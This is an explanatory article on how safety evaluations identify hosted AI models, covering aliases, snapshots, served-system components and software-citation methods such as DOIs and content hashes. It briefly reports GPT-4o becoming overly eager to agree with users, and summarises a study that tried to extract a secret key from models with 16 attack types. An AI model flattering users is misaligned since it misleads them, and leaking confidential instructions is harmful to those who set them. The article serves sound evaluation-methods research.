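# Identifying and Citing Hosted AI Models in Safety Evaluations

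## Why a safety evaluation must say which system it tested

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers, and people use it over the internet without having its files. Most of the best-known AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, work this way. Researchers who test hosted models for safety publish their results under the model's name, and readers take that name to mean the system the researchers tested. But the provider can change what runs under that name.

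When people say "the model", they usually mean its weights, which are produced by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes weights as numbers for the strength of the connections inside a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly and which largely determine the output for a given input. Some developers publish their weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) calls a model "open-weight" when outsiders can obtain the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. It contrasts this with a closed model, which takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. A researcher with an open-weight model and sufficient hardware can keep a copy and run the same version for as long as the copy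 lasts. Companies also host open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware, but those customers are in much the same position as users of a closed model, because they see only the output and have to trust the host about the rest.

### How a request reaches a hosted model

A program uses a hosted model by sending requests to an endpoint, a service the provider runs at a network address. Each request contains a prompt, perhaps some settings, and a model ID, a short string that identifies which model to run. OpenAI's documentation gives gpt-6-astra as an example. The same model can be available at more than one address and under different IDs. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through two endpoints under the ID anthropic.claude-fable-5, while Anthropic's own service uses IDs without the company prefix. An ID may refer to one fixed release, called a snapshot,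 or it may be an alias that the provider can point to a newer snapshot.

A hosted model's answer depends on more than its weights. The provider may put standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text. Safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content, may block the request or the reply. Routing software chooses which machines handle the request, and sampling settings control how the next word is drawn from the model's ranked candidates. The served system is everything that shapes an answer, including these components, the weights, and the underlying software and hardware. Policy documents make a similar distinction. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists content filters among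 those components.

A model's name sometimes identifies only its weights and sometimes the weights together with their safeguards. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which vetted users can access directly. The two have identical weights but different safeguards.

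### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of whether a model or system does, or could do, something harmful. Testers may check whether it helps with a weapon, whether a cleverly worded prompt can bypass its restrictions (a "jailbreak"), or whether it takes destructive actions when it controls a computer. Testers often collect a set of harmful requests, send each to the model, grade the answers and report a rate.

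OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety evaluations whose main metric is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built the test from conversations that its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates do not estimate how often ordinary users meet a harmful answer. It also ran the test without system-level safeguards to see the model's underlying behavior. That is a sensible choice for a developer, but an outsider who sends the same prompts through the public service may be testing a different system, one that includes those safeguards.

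The system through which a model is served can affect its safety results. When Anthropic tested its new model on claude.ai, its consumer website, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Such a score measures the whole served system, so reporting it under the model's name alone leaves out part of what produced it.

### One name, two results

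In an invented example, a team sends 500 harmful requests to a hosted model and gets 20 harmful answers. It publishes a rate of 4% and identifies what it tested only by the model's name. Six months later, a second team repeats the test under the same model name and gets 35 harmful answers out of 500, or 7%. The second team can't tell from the first team's report whether both tests used the same system.

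The first result may have been wrong. The graders may have missed some harmful answers, or the team may have been lucky, since a model can answer the same request differently at different times. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports running one safety benchmark five times on the same model. The scores varied enough that a reader's interpretation could depend on whether a particular run scored well or badly.

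The teams may also have measured different things. Testers of Claude Fable 5 had to decide how to score questions that it declined and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers in a blended score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. These were tests of ability, but a safety team must also decide whether to credit the model named in the report when the substitute gives a harmless reply. Methods also change over time within a single company. OpenAI cautions that scores from its older system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed.

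The system itself may also have changed between the two tests. In April 2025, for example, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually eager to agree with them. OpenAI traced the behavior to a training update and withdrew it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model was called "GPT-4o" throughout, and researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. Providers also use one name for several versions. When OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with earlier models, it notes that the figures for those models may come from later versions than the ones it scored at launch.

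Safety scores can differ greatly between versions of a model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave a series of OpenAI models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each, using 16 types of attack. Two snapshots both called GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% and 16.11% of attempts, while three snapshots of GPT-4o all stayed at about 1% or below. These models are now old, and the releases had distinct full IDs, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often systems change unannounced. But a reader who knows only a model's common name may be missing a difference as large as the one between the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots.

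If the second team knew that the system had stayed the same, it could rule out this last explanation and look for a mistake or a difference in method. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that without this knowledge, a failed replication isn't evidence against anything in particular. More testing wouldn't solve the problem, because even 50,000 requests would only give the second team a very precise estimate of today's rate, without helping it learn what the first team had tested. A matching result of 4% would also be ambiguous, since two different systems could have the same rate.

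Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers on language models that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. They found that 53 described the model in too little detail to identify it precisely, and none of the 53 discussed the problem. The 53 include papers on downloadable models as well as hosted ones. For downloadable models, the missing detail may be the numerical precision at which the researchers ran the weights.

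*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to score language understanding in safety-critical settings, lists the exact model identifiers requested and the dates on the result files. The provider gave no identifier for an unchangeable snapshot, so the paper includes a warning that later users may not reach the same one. Michaelov and colleagues see modest value in such records because an approximate version and a date can at least alert readers when they should definitely not assume the same behavior.

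### Three uses of a safety result

People usually read a safety result to learn more than what happened on the day of the test. Ristea and Mavroudis describe three ways to reuse a result, all of which require the name to keep referring to the same system.

The second team in the example was attempting replication, the most familiar of them. Ristea and Mavroudis consider the loss of replication especially serious in research on misuse, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and on sensitive subjects such as mental health, because independent replication is a central safeguard there.

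An audit needs the link to hold for longer. Suppose a regulator accepts the 4% rate as good enough and certifies the model. The certificate is supposed to last until something changes, so someone has to be able to tell when it does. The difficulty can begin before release, when an auditor examines an early version and the provider then releases what it describes as the same model. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, if nobody outside the company can check for changes, the auditor can only repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every use of the model as possibly uncertified. Both are expensive, and neither lets people rely on the certificate for as long as nothing changes.

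Ristea and Mavroudis illustrate the point with Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as the remedy. The case fits their argument loosely, since they describe no earlier certificate that a change of version could have invalidated. But it does show that regulators also need to know the version, here to establish what went wrong and whether xAI had fixed it.

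The last use applies a result from one provider's copy of a model to another's. A hospital might read about the 4% rate and then use the model through a different cloud company, for legal reasons or because its data is already there. For example, OpenAI's models are available through Microsoft's Azure, and Anthropic's through AWS. Outside firms also host open-weight models, and may compress them to save money. The same model name does not guarantee that the second company runs the same weights behind the same safeguards, so the hospital cannot assume the published figure applies. This problem exists even if no one has changed anything since the test, because the two copies may have differed from the start.

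### Two claims inside one result

All three uses depend on a distinction between two kinds of claim that published results tend to blur. When the first team reports that the model gives harmful answers 4% of the time, it makes what Ristea and Mavroudis call a substantive claim, that some system, on some date, gave 20 harmful answers to 500 requests. It also makes what they call a referential claim, that a person who uses the model's name now will reach that system.

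They also define the referential claim formally. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model ID, and let *c* be the context in which someone uses it, such as a date, region and user account. Then *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration of the served system that the identifier refers to, or nothing if the identifier no longer works. The identifier is stable over a range of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. A safety claim is "bound" if its identifier still works and is stable over all the contexts in which people mean to rely on the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound". If the provider replaces a safety classifier three months after the first team's test, the 4% remains true of the system the team tested, but a later reader can't use the name to reach that system.

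Read literally, the definition treats any change as a new configuration, so every claim would lose its link to the tested system whenever an engineer patched a server. Ristea and Mavroudis avoid this by counting only "materially different" configurations as a failure, and by including in a configuration only what may materially affect the behavior under test. This is reasonable, but it makes stability depend on the particular claim. New hardware might not affect a refusal rate but still change the exact wording of the answers, which would matter to a different study. People outside the company must also judge what is material, though they usually cannot see what changed.

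Not every use of a result needs both claims. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for what they call existence proofs, which aim to show that a system can do a certain thing at all. Twenty harmful answers prove that a commercial service produced harmful answers, regardless of which model runs under its name today. Evaluation in the fuller sense uses past results to inform expectations about future behavior. They hold that closed models are suitable for this only in principle, and only if the researcher can deal with what they call the versioning problem, which is that past outputs are informative only if the same label still refers to the same model.

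Software citation is a developed practice for identifying ordinary software. An author cites one specific release, using an identifier that some organization commits to keeping functional. The practice is based on unique identification, version, persistence, access and credit. How far can these ideas support a claim about which system was tested when only the provider can hold a copy of the model?

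## How software citation identifies a release

Scientists often mention the software they used without identifying it. *Software citation principles* (Smith et al., 2016) cites a study of 90 randomly chosen biology articles that contained 286 mentions of software. In 31% of the mentions, the authors gave only a name in the text. In 37%, they cited a publication, such as a paper introducing the software, but this doesn't show which release they ran. In another 19%, they cited the program like a laboratory instrument, typically by name and maker.

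Larger studies have found even less formal citation. Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues (2026) report in *Best practices in software citation* that as few as 16% to 25% of software mentions include a formal citation. Of those citations, 84% to 89% pointed to an article rather than the software itself. These studies count only software that authors mention, so the share of all software used that is properly cited is probably lower still. Specialists nonetheless broadly agree on how to cite ordinary software.

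### Six principles

Smith et al. wrote for a working group of FORCE11, an organization that tries to improve scholarly communication. The group adapted its six principles from earlier ones for citing data.

Two of the principles mainly concern recognition. Under "importance", software has the same standing as papers and data, so authors should cite it in the reference list. Under "credit and attribution", a citation should give scholarly credit and legal attribution to everyone who contributed. A citation could satisfy both principles and still leave readers unsure which release the authors ran.

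The other four bear on reproducibility:

- **Unique identification:** a citation should include an identifier that computers can process, that is unique worldwide, and that at least the specialists in the field recognize.
- **Persistence:** the identifier and the description attached to it should last, even beyond the life of the software.
- **Accessibility:** a citation should help people obtain the software, along with the documentation and data they need to use it. The software need not be free. For a commercial program, a product number or a page where people can buy it may be enough.
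- **Specificity:** a citation should identify the particular version used, in as much detail as necessary, for example with a version number or the variant for a particular platform.

The persistence requirement covers only the identifier and the description, not the program. Smith et al. accept that a version may disappear, but they still want authors to cite it and explain how they obtained it. The specificity requirement, "as specific as necessary", leaves room for judgment because someone has to decide which differences matter, as with Ristea and Mavroudis's "materially different" configurations.

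Smith et al. also warn that citing the specific software is necessary but not sufficient for reproducing a result. A person repeating the work also needs to know how the authors configured the program and what platform they ran it on. Broekgaarden, Van-Lane and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research*, regard citation as mainly a way to give credit. They say it can't replace measures such as listing the other software a program depends on.

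### How a release gets a DOI

Suppose a research group finishes version 1.1 of an analysis program. The group keeps the source code in a repository on GitHub, a website for hosting projects that use the version-control program Git. Each time the group saves a set of changes, Git creates a "commit", a record of the whole project at that moment, and computes an identifier for it. The group marks the release by attaching the tag "v1.1" to one commit.

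Smith et al. recommend against relying on a repository link and commit identifier to cite software, because the owners can delete the repository, move the project to another system or overwrite its history. They accept this kind of citation as a fallback when the developers never registered the release.

To make the release properly citable, the group deposits a copy in an archive that commits to preserving it. Broekgaarden and colleagues recommend Zenodo, a free archive supported by the physics laboratory CERN, which can automatically collect each new release from GitHub. The deposit includes metadata, a structured description that lists the program's name, authors, version number and release date. Zenodo publishes this information on a public landing page and registers a DOI that links to it.

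The DOI leads to a landing page that describes the file, rather than directly to the file, so that the description can remain available if the file is removed. DataCite, through which Zenodo registers its DOIs, tells archives in *Best Practices for DOI Registration* to replace the landing page of a removed item with a "tombstone page" that explains why the item is gone.

Zenodo registers two DOIs at the first deposit. The version DOI stands for that release alone, and the concept DOI stands for the whole series. Each later release gets its own version DOI, while the concept DOI stays the same. In *What is DOI versioning?*, Zenodo gives the example of a program with two releases:

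| What the DOI stands for | DOI |
|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 10.5281/zenodo.60943 |
| Version 1.1 | 10.5281/zenodo.800648 |
| All versions | 10.5281/zenodo.705645 |

The version number doesn't appear in the DOI itself. Zenodo considers including it bad practice because such details may change while a DOI must not, and because software can't reliably interpret a suffix such as ".v2". The metadata links the DOIs instead, and DataCite's *Versioning* describes two pairs of relations for doing so. In the example, the entry for version 1.1 would have the relation IsVersionOf to the concept DOI and IsNewVersionOf to the DOI for version 1.0. In return, the concept DOI's entry would have the relation HasVersion to version 1.1, and the entry for version 1.0 would have IsPreviousVersionOf. A reader who starts from any of the three DOIs can therefore find the other two.

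An author reporting a result should cite the version DOI. According to The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, a concept DOI always resolves to the latest version. A reader who follows it a year later may reach a release that didn't exist when the author did the work.

Two papers use these identifiers carefully. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of models that developers have shrunk to run more cheaply, cites the version DOI for release 1.2.0 of its code and results, and uses the concept DOI only to refer to the series. It also lists the DOI of the superseded release 1.0.0, so that anyone who has that release can identify it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of decision-making that includes language models, ties every key empirical claim to a tagged commit and replaces that reference with a version DOI once the authors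 have archived the commit. Its policy rules out citing a homepage or blog.

How precisely a version DOI identifies a release depends on the archive's rules. DataCite recommends a new DOI after a major change but allows the same DOI to be kept after a minor one, and it lets each archive decide which changes are major. Zenodo registers a new DOI for every new version of an upload. Someone who relies on a DOI from another archive may need to check that archive's policy.

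Developers can also put citation details in the repository itself, in a form that software can read. A CITATION.cff file, written in the Citation File Format, lists the authors, version and preferred citation, and GitHub uses it to display a "Cite this repository" button. A second format, CodeMeta, is meant for exchanging descriptions of software between archives and search services. In *Software Citation Implementation Challenges*, Katz, Bouquin and colleagues (2019) call the Citation File Format a "front-end" format and CodeMeta a "back-end" one, and suggest that developers write the CITATION.cff file and convert it to CodeMeta.

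When Zenodo automatically archives a GitHub release, it issues the DOI only after archiving, so the CITATION.cff file inside the release can't contain that release's version DOI. A reader who copies the citation from the file may therefore cite the previous release. Broekgaarden and colleagues suggest putting the concept DOI in the file as a partial fix, or reserving the new DOI before publishing the release.

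### Identifiers computed from the content

A DOI works because organizations maintain it. If the archive moves the landing page, someone has to update the registry. Software Heritage, which runs a large public archive of source code, calls identifiers of this kind extrinsic. Its *Intrinsic and Extrinsic identifiers* compares them to passport numbers, which have little or no relation to their holders and mean nothing without the official register.

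An intrinsic identifier comes from the thing it identifies. For example, a chemist can work out the chemical formula NaCl from a grain of salt without looking anything up. For digital files, the equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from the file's bytes. The same bytes always produce the same hash, so anyone who has the file can reproduce it.

The SoftWare Hash IDentifier, or SWHID, applies this method to source code. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670:2025, in April 2025. SWHID Working Group's *Core identifiers* gives the procedure for a single file:

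1. Write the word "blob", a space, the file's length in bytes, and a byte with the value zero.
2. Add the contents of the file.
3. Run the result through the hash function SHA-1, which returns 40 characters.
4. Put "swh:1:cnt:" in front, where "1" is the version of the scheme and "cnt" means the contents of a file.

Git computes its own file hashes in the same way. Gouders (2024) works through an example in Git's manual (*Documentation/user-manual.txt*), using a file that contains the words "Hello world". The file is 12 bytes long, including the newline, and the procedure gives a hash beginning 802992c4. Gouders then checks the result with Git's own command, which returns the same hash.

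Changing one byte of a file produces a completely different hash. In a textbook example from Git, a file that reads "version 1" has a hash beginning 83baae61, and changing the text to "version 2" produces a hash beginning 1f7a7a47. Comparing the hashes shows that the files differ but not by how much, so it can't distinguish a corrected typo in a comment from a removed safety check.

The same method extends to a whole project. The identifier for a directory comes from the names, access rights and hashes of everything in it. The identifier for a commit comes from the directory's identifier, the earlier commits, and details such as the author and date. The identifier for a release depends on the commit that the release points to. Changing one byte in a file therefore changes the identifier of every directory, commit and release that includes it, so a single release identifier can specify the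 exact contents of thousands of files.

An attacker can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Zacchiroli (2026), in *Version 2 of SWHID, ISO/IEC 18670:2025?*, explains that SWHIDs use a modified SHA-1 that detects such cases and doesn't return a hash. Zacchiroli, a co-author of the specification, acknowledges that this isn't a full solution and says that a second version with stronger hashes is in preparation. It will probably use SHA-256, but has no release date yet.

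A reader also can't learn from a hash where to find a file, who wrote it, or whether a copy still exists. A working group on identifying source code, which included FORCE11, concluded that research software needs both kinds of identifier. In March 2026, DataCite made the two easier to combine by adding SWHIDs to the kinds of identifier that a DOI's metadata can link to.

Hashes work for proprietary software too. In Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026), Agustín Benito Bethencourt, who promotes the standard to companies, describes a demonstration in which a customer checks a proprietary program against the supplier's list of what it should contain. The customer can do this because the supplier has delivered the program, whereas the user of a hosted model has no file to check.

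### The gap for closed software

Katz and colleagues divide software into six types, based on three distinctions. Software is open source if people may view and reuse its code, and closed otherwise. It is published if an archive preserves a copy and gives it an identifier that resolves, so code that is only on GitHub counts as unpublished. The third distinction is between a concept, which is the software as a whole (Microsoft Word), and a version, which is one concrete release (Word 16.0.1).

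| Type | Example | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Open source concept | The Application Skeleton package | Its repository, or a paper or manual about it |
| Open source, unpublished version | The same package at one commit | A SWHID from Software Heritage's archive |
| Open source, published version | Release 1.2 of the package on Zenodo | The version DOI |
| Closed source concept | The statistics program SAS/STAT | A product name, product number or web page |
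| Closed source, unpublished version | SAS/STAT 14.3 | A product name with a version number, or a web page |
| Closed source, published version | A closed program in a university archive | A link to the release, a product number, or a name and version |

All three suggestions for closed software begin with "Perhaps". Katz and colleagues acknowledge that there was no generally accepted solution for closed versions, or for concepts, whether open or closed. They also mention public registries, where people can create entries for programs they didn't write. These entries can be cited, but they don't preserve copies of the programs.

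A snapshot of a closed hosted model fits best among the unpublished versions of closed software, while a family name such as "GPT-4o" is closer to a concept. The fit isn't exact because customers install SAS, unlike a hosted model, and can keep running a version they have, such as 14.3. Katz and colleagues list software delivered as a service as a separate form of distribution and say that questions about distribution remain open. Smith et al. believe that their principles also apply to services but leave the details for later.

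Secrecy is only part of the obstacle, because closed software can still have a published version. An archive can preserve a program and describe it publicly without letting the public download it, and DataCite requires only the description to be open. But someone with a copy has to make the deposit, and DataCite allows an organization to assign DOIs only to content for which it is responsible. An evaluator therefore can't deposit a closed hosted model or register a DataCite DOI for it. Whether its developer could do either is a separate question.

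The FAIR principles for research software, published by Barker and colleagues in 2022, are meant to make software findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under these principles, each version should have its own identifier, and its description should remain available after the software is gone. The principles give developers a clear standard, but they don't help outside users whose supplier ignores them.

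For software that can't be public, Broekgaarden and colleagues recommend a Research Resource Identifier (RRID), a registry number best known in the life sciences, which would give evaluators a persistent identifier to cite. However, Smith et al. describe RRIDs as a proposed way to identify software packages rather than specific versions, so readers might learn from an RRID that two teams used the same product, but not whether they used the same release. When authors can't recover the version, Broekgaarden and colleagues tell them to give an approximate date of use and the repository's address, because they consider an ambiguous citation better than none.

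An outsider therefore still has no standard way to give a specific closed release a persistent, checkable identifier. The 2026 guidance is much more useful when the author can obtain the files.

### Citing a model with downloadable weights

Open-weight models are a case where the practice carries over well. Suppose the first team in the earlier invented example had tested a downloadable model called Example-7B, and had found the same 20 harmful answers in 500. The developer shares the model on Hugging Face, a website that keeps each model in a Git repository. The team could identify what it downloaded with four details, all invented here:

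| Detail | Example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | example-lab/Example-7B | Where the team got the model |
| Commit hash | 3f9c1e7… | The state of the whole repository, including settings files |
| SHA-256 hash of the weights | a41d08b2… | A direct check on the weights |
| Version DOI | 10.1234/ab12-cd34 | A lasting description, with credit to the developer |

The repository name alone is a weak citation, because the developer can upload new weights under the same name. The commit hash identifies the exact version of the repository that was downloaded. Weight files can be many gigabytes, so Git repositories often keep them in separate storage and include only a small text file for each, containing its SHA-256 hash. The commit hash covers these text files, so it also identifies the weights.

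The team should still report the hash of the weights separately. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the model's description, the commit hash changes but the weights don't. And if the developer deletes the repository, a person with an old copy of the weights can still use the hash to prove that it is the right one. Large models often come as several weight files, and the team needs to list a hash for each.

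The DOI is useful for the reference list, where an entry might give Example Lab as the author, then the year, the model's name and version, and the version DOI. The hashes could go in the methods section or an appendix. Some open-weight models have no DOI, in which case the team can cite the repository and commit, as Smith et al. allow for other software.

The second team can download the model, compute the hashes and compare them with the published ones. If they match, a change in the weights can't be the reason the team got 35 harmful answers instead of 20.

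A DOI without a hash would be riskier for a model than for most software. *Algorithmic Identity Based on Metaparameters* (2026) proposes a new DOI when a developer completely retrains a model, but only a suffix or a new version number in the metadata for small fixes. That may suit someone who wants to credit the developer, but it could mislead a safety evaluator, because fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) can make a model less safe without a complete retraining. Any such change to the weights would alter the file hash, whether or not the developer considered it significant.

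Metadata can also show how models are related. DataCite's *Connecting to Works* lists relations including IsDerivedFrom, which would suit a fine-tuned model, and IsVariantFormOf, which might suit a compressed copy. *FAIR4ML Metadata Schema* (Castro, Garijo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a vocabulary specifically for trained models. It builds on the same web standard as CodeMeta and has fields for training and evaluation data, the model's intended use and risks, and the model from which it was fine-tuned. The June 2024 draft has no dedicated field for the conditions under which someone ran the model, but a developer could describe them in the free-text field for usage instructions.

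The four details leave out those conditions, one of which is numerical precision. The file might store each weight in 16 bits, but a tester can save memory by having the software round the weights to 8 or 4 bits as it loads them. The file on disk doesn't change, so two teams can report the same hash while calculating with different weights.

Another is the inference software, which loads the weights and computes the answers. Different programs, or different releases of the same one, may do the arithmetic slightly differently, which can sometimes change which word the model outputs.

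The prompt template can matter more. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and the template puts those markers around the user's request. It may also add a default system prompt. If the repository includes the developer's template, as it often does, the commit hash identifies that too. But the testing software may use a different template or none, which might change how often the model refuses requests.

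In software citation, such details are part of the record of the experiment. Van-Lane and colleagues recommend citing the main software in the reference list and putting the versions of everything it depends on in a separate machine-readable file. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* goes further and lists a SHA-256 hash for its container image, a package that bundles a program with the other software it needs. The first team could do the same for its inference software and also record the precision, template and sampling settings. A container doesn't include the hardware, so the team would also have to note which processors it used.

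## Model aliases and snapshots

A team that tests a hosted model can usually cite only the model ID, whereas a team that tests a downloaded model can publish a hash of its weights. How useful the ID is as a citation depends on what the provider has promised to serve under that ID.

In the notation of Ristea and Mavroudis, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that ID *i* reaches in context *c*. Let a context consist of a time, a user and a region, and let *w*(*s*) be the weights in configuration *s*. An ID names a snapshot if the provider promises that *w*(*r*(*i*; *c*)) will be the same in every context where the ID works. It is an alias if the provider may change which snapshot it leads to. To resolve an alias, the provider looks up *a*(*i*, *t*), the snapshot assigned to the alias at time *t*, and then sends the request to a configuration that serves that snapshot.

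Ristea and Mavroudis don't separate the weights from the rest of the configuration in this way. For them, a claim is bound only if the ID leads to materially the same configuration wherever people mean to rely on the claim. An alias can meet that condition as well as a snapshot ID if, for example, a team compares two prompts in one afternoon and the provider changes nothing in that time. A snapshot ID can also fail the condition, for example if the provider tightens a safety classifier.

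A model name can also refer to different configurations on the same day. Ristea and Mavroudis list gradual rollouts, experiments that give randomly chosen users a different version, country-specific deployments, and account-specific policies. Two teams could send the same request to the same model name at the same time and reach different systems, so the date of a test doesn't always identify the system tested.

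### Branches, tags and hashes

Names in Git work similarly. A branch points to the newest commit added to it, whereas a tag is meant to keep pointing to the same commit, although the project's owners can move or delete it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe branches as stable only for short periods, tags as stable by convention and commit hashes as stable by design.

| Name in Git | What keeps it in place | Closest equivalent for a hosted model |
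|---|---|---|
| Branch | Nothing, since it is meant to move | Alias |
| Tag | The owners' decision to leave it alone | Snapshot ID |
| Commit hash | The content itself | None |

Comparing snapshot IDs to Git tags makes the IDs seem slightly more reliable than they are. Someone who copied a Git project last year has the old commit hash and can see that a tag has moved, but the user of a hosted model has nothing to compare and so can't detect a similar change.

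The advice to "pin" a model version also comes from ordinary software. A program can include a lockfile, which lists the exact version of each package it depends on. A version number is only an entry in a registry, so developers added hashes, which let the installer check that it downloaded the right package. Pinning a hosted model provides a version number but no hash to check the model against.

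### What providers promise about their names

Anthropic changed its naming rule with the Claude 4.6 generation. Earlier IDs end in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic's own service also accepts the alias claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the latest dated snapshot of that version. In October 2025, Anthropic told developers that it typically moved aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, so a snapshot's release date doesn't show exactly when an alias began pointing to it. Anthropic recommended the full ID for production use. It also stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical on its own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's, which would help someone apply a result from one cloud to another.

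Claude model IDs from the 4.6 generation onward have no date, but an undated ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6 is still a snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these IDs point to the latest version. It promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing ID and to release any updated version under a new one. Anthropic must be using "configuration" more narrowly than Ristea and Mavroudis do, since it also warns that the safety classifiers and other serving components can change.

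OpenAI's older models have a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and a shorter alias, such as gpt-4o. Its newer names are harder to interpret. OpenAI's developer documentation page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists only gpt-6-astra under snapshots and aliases, and gives it as the default snapshot. According to the page, snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behavior remains consistent, which implies that gpt-6-astra is fixed. But the page has no statement like Anthropic's that an undated name will never point to a later release.

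OpenAI has moved undated model names to new snapshots before. According to its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI released the video model sora-2 and the voice model gpt-realtime-mini in October 2025. On January 13, 2026, it moved both names to December snapshots and provided dated IDs for developers who still needed the October versions. If OpenAI did the same with gpt-6-astra, the name would become an alias without any change in its spelling.

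A version number can also refer to more than one model. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, but "GPT-5.6" alone in a paper could mean any of the three.

OpenAI also offers chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT. It introduced the name on May 5, 2026, and announced further updates on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7. In the announcements, OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" that "points to" the latest model, though it is plainly an alias, and doesn't name the release it points to. Until June, OpenAI described that model as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but in August it changed the description to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI recommends its other models for products and offers chat-latest for trying out improvements.

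Google sorts Gemini model names into four categories. A "stable" name refers to a specific model, but Google says only that stable models "usually don't change," which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. A "preview" name refers to a model that Google may withdraw with two weeks' notice, and an "experimental" name refers to one that may change or disappear. A "latest" name is an alias, and Google promises two weeks' notice by email before pointing it to a different model.

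Google's example of a stable name is gemini-3.5-flash, released in May 2026. Google (2026) announced in its changelog on October 8 that it had deprecated this model and was automatically redirecting its requests to gemini-3.6-flash. On the same day, requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which was less than two months old, began going to gemini-3.8-flash. A team that repeated an old test under either name would get answers from a newer model.

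More recent redirections cross between product lines. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements, reports that from December 1, requests for gemini-2.5-pro go to gemini-3.8-flash. Google had announced the change a month earlier. Redirection may keep customers' products working, but it can also cause a replication to use the wrong model. Google Cloud, which offers Gemini models through a separate service, typically returns an error when a request names a retired model. In the formal account, the name then resolves to nothing. The error prevents a replication, but it doesn't produce a result from the wrong model.

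Even a model name that includes a date has not always referred to a single version. In April 2025, Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On May 6, it released a newer version, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and redirected the older name to it (Google, 2026). On June 26, it redirected both names to the stable gemini-2.5-pro. The "03-25" name had referred to three releases in under twelve weeks. Google labeled it a preview, which gave developers some warning, but someone reading a paper might reasonably have assumed that the date fixed the version.

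DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, has named aliases on its own service after their function. According to its change log, the alias deepseek-chat moved to DeepSeek-V3-0324 in March 2025 and to DeepSeek-V3.1 that August. The downloadable weights have had more specific names, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, a 2026 release that the programmer Simon Willison describes as a 167-gigabyte download from Hugging Face. An evaluator who needs a fixed version can keep the weights, but testing them on another computer isn't the same as testing DeepSeek's service.

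Other companies that offer Chinese models add their own names. Nous Research lists Moonshot AI's model under the undated name moonshotai/kimi-k2.7-code and a "canonical" name ending in 20260612. For GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, Nous Research's catalog puts a dated name in a field called "aliases." In that field, an alias is only an alternative name, and the term doesn't imply that the name can later point to a different version.

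OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, offers aliases that point to the newest available model in a family. These aliases begin with a tilde and end in "latest," as in ~anthropic/claude-opus-latest. OpenRouter recommends a specific model name when reproducibility matters, but suggests the aliases for testing software that should always benchmark the newest model. Either choice makes sense as long as the published result gives the name of the model that answered, which OpenRouter includes in the response.

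Using an alias can also change how OpenRouter handles a request. Suppose a team turns off reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before answering, and the alias then moves to a model that always reasons. OpenRouter changes the setting to the lowest level the new model supports, and the team's code keeps running. If the team had requested the new model by its specific name, OpenRouter would have rejected the request.

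### What a name's form tells a reader

With current model names, readers can no longer assume that a date indicates a snapshot and the lack of one indicates an alias, as they often could until recently.

| Model ID | Date in the ID | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | No | Alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | No | Snapshot |
| gpt-5.6 | No | Alias for gpt-5.6-sol |
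| gpt-6-astra | No | The only listed snapshot of GPT-6 Astra |
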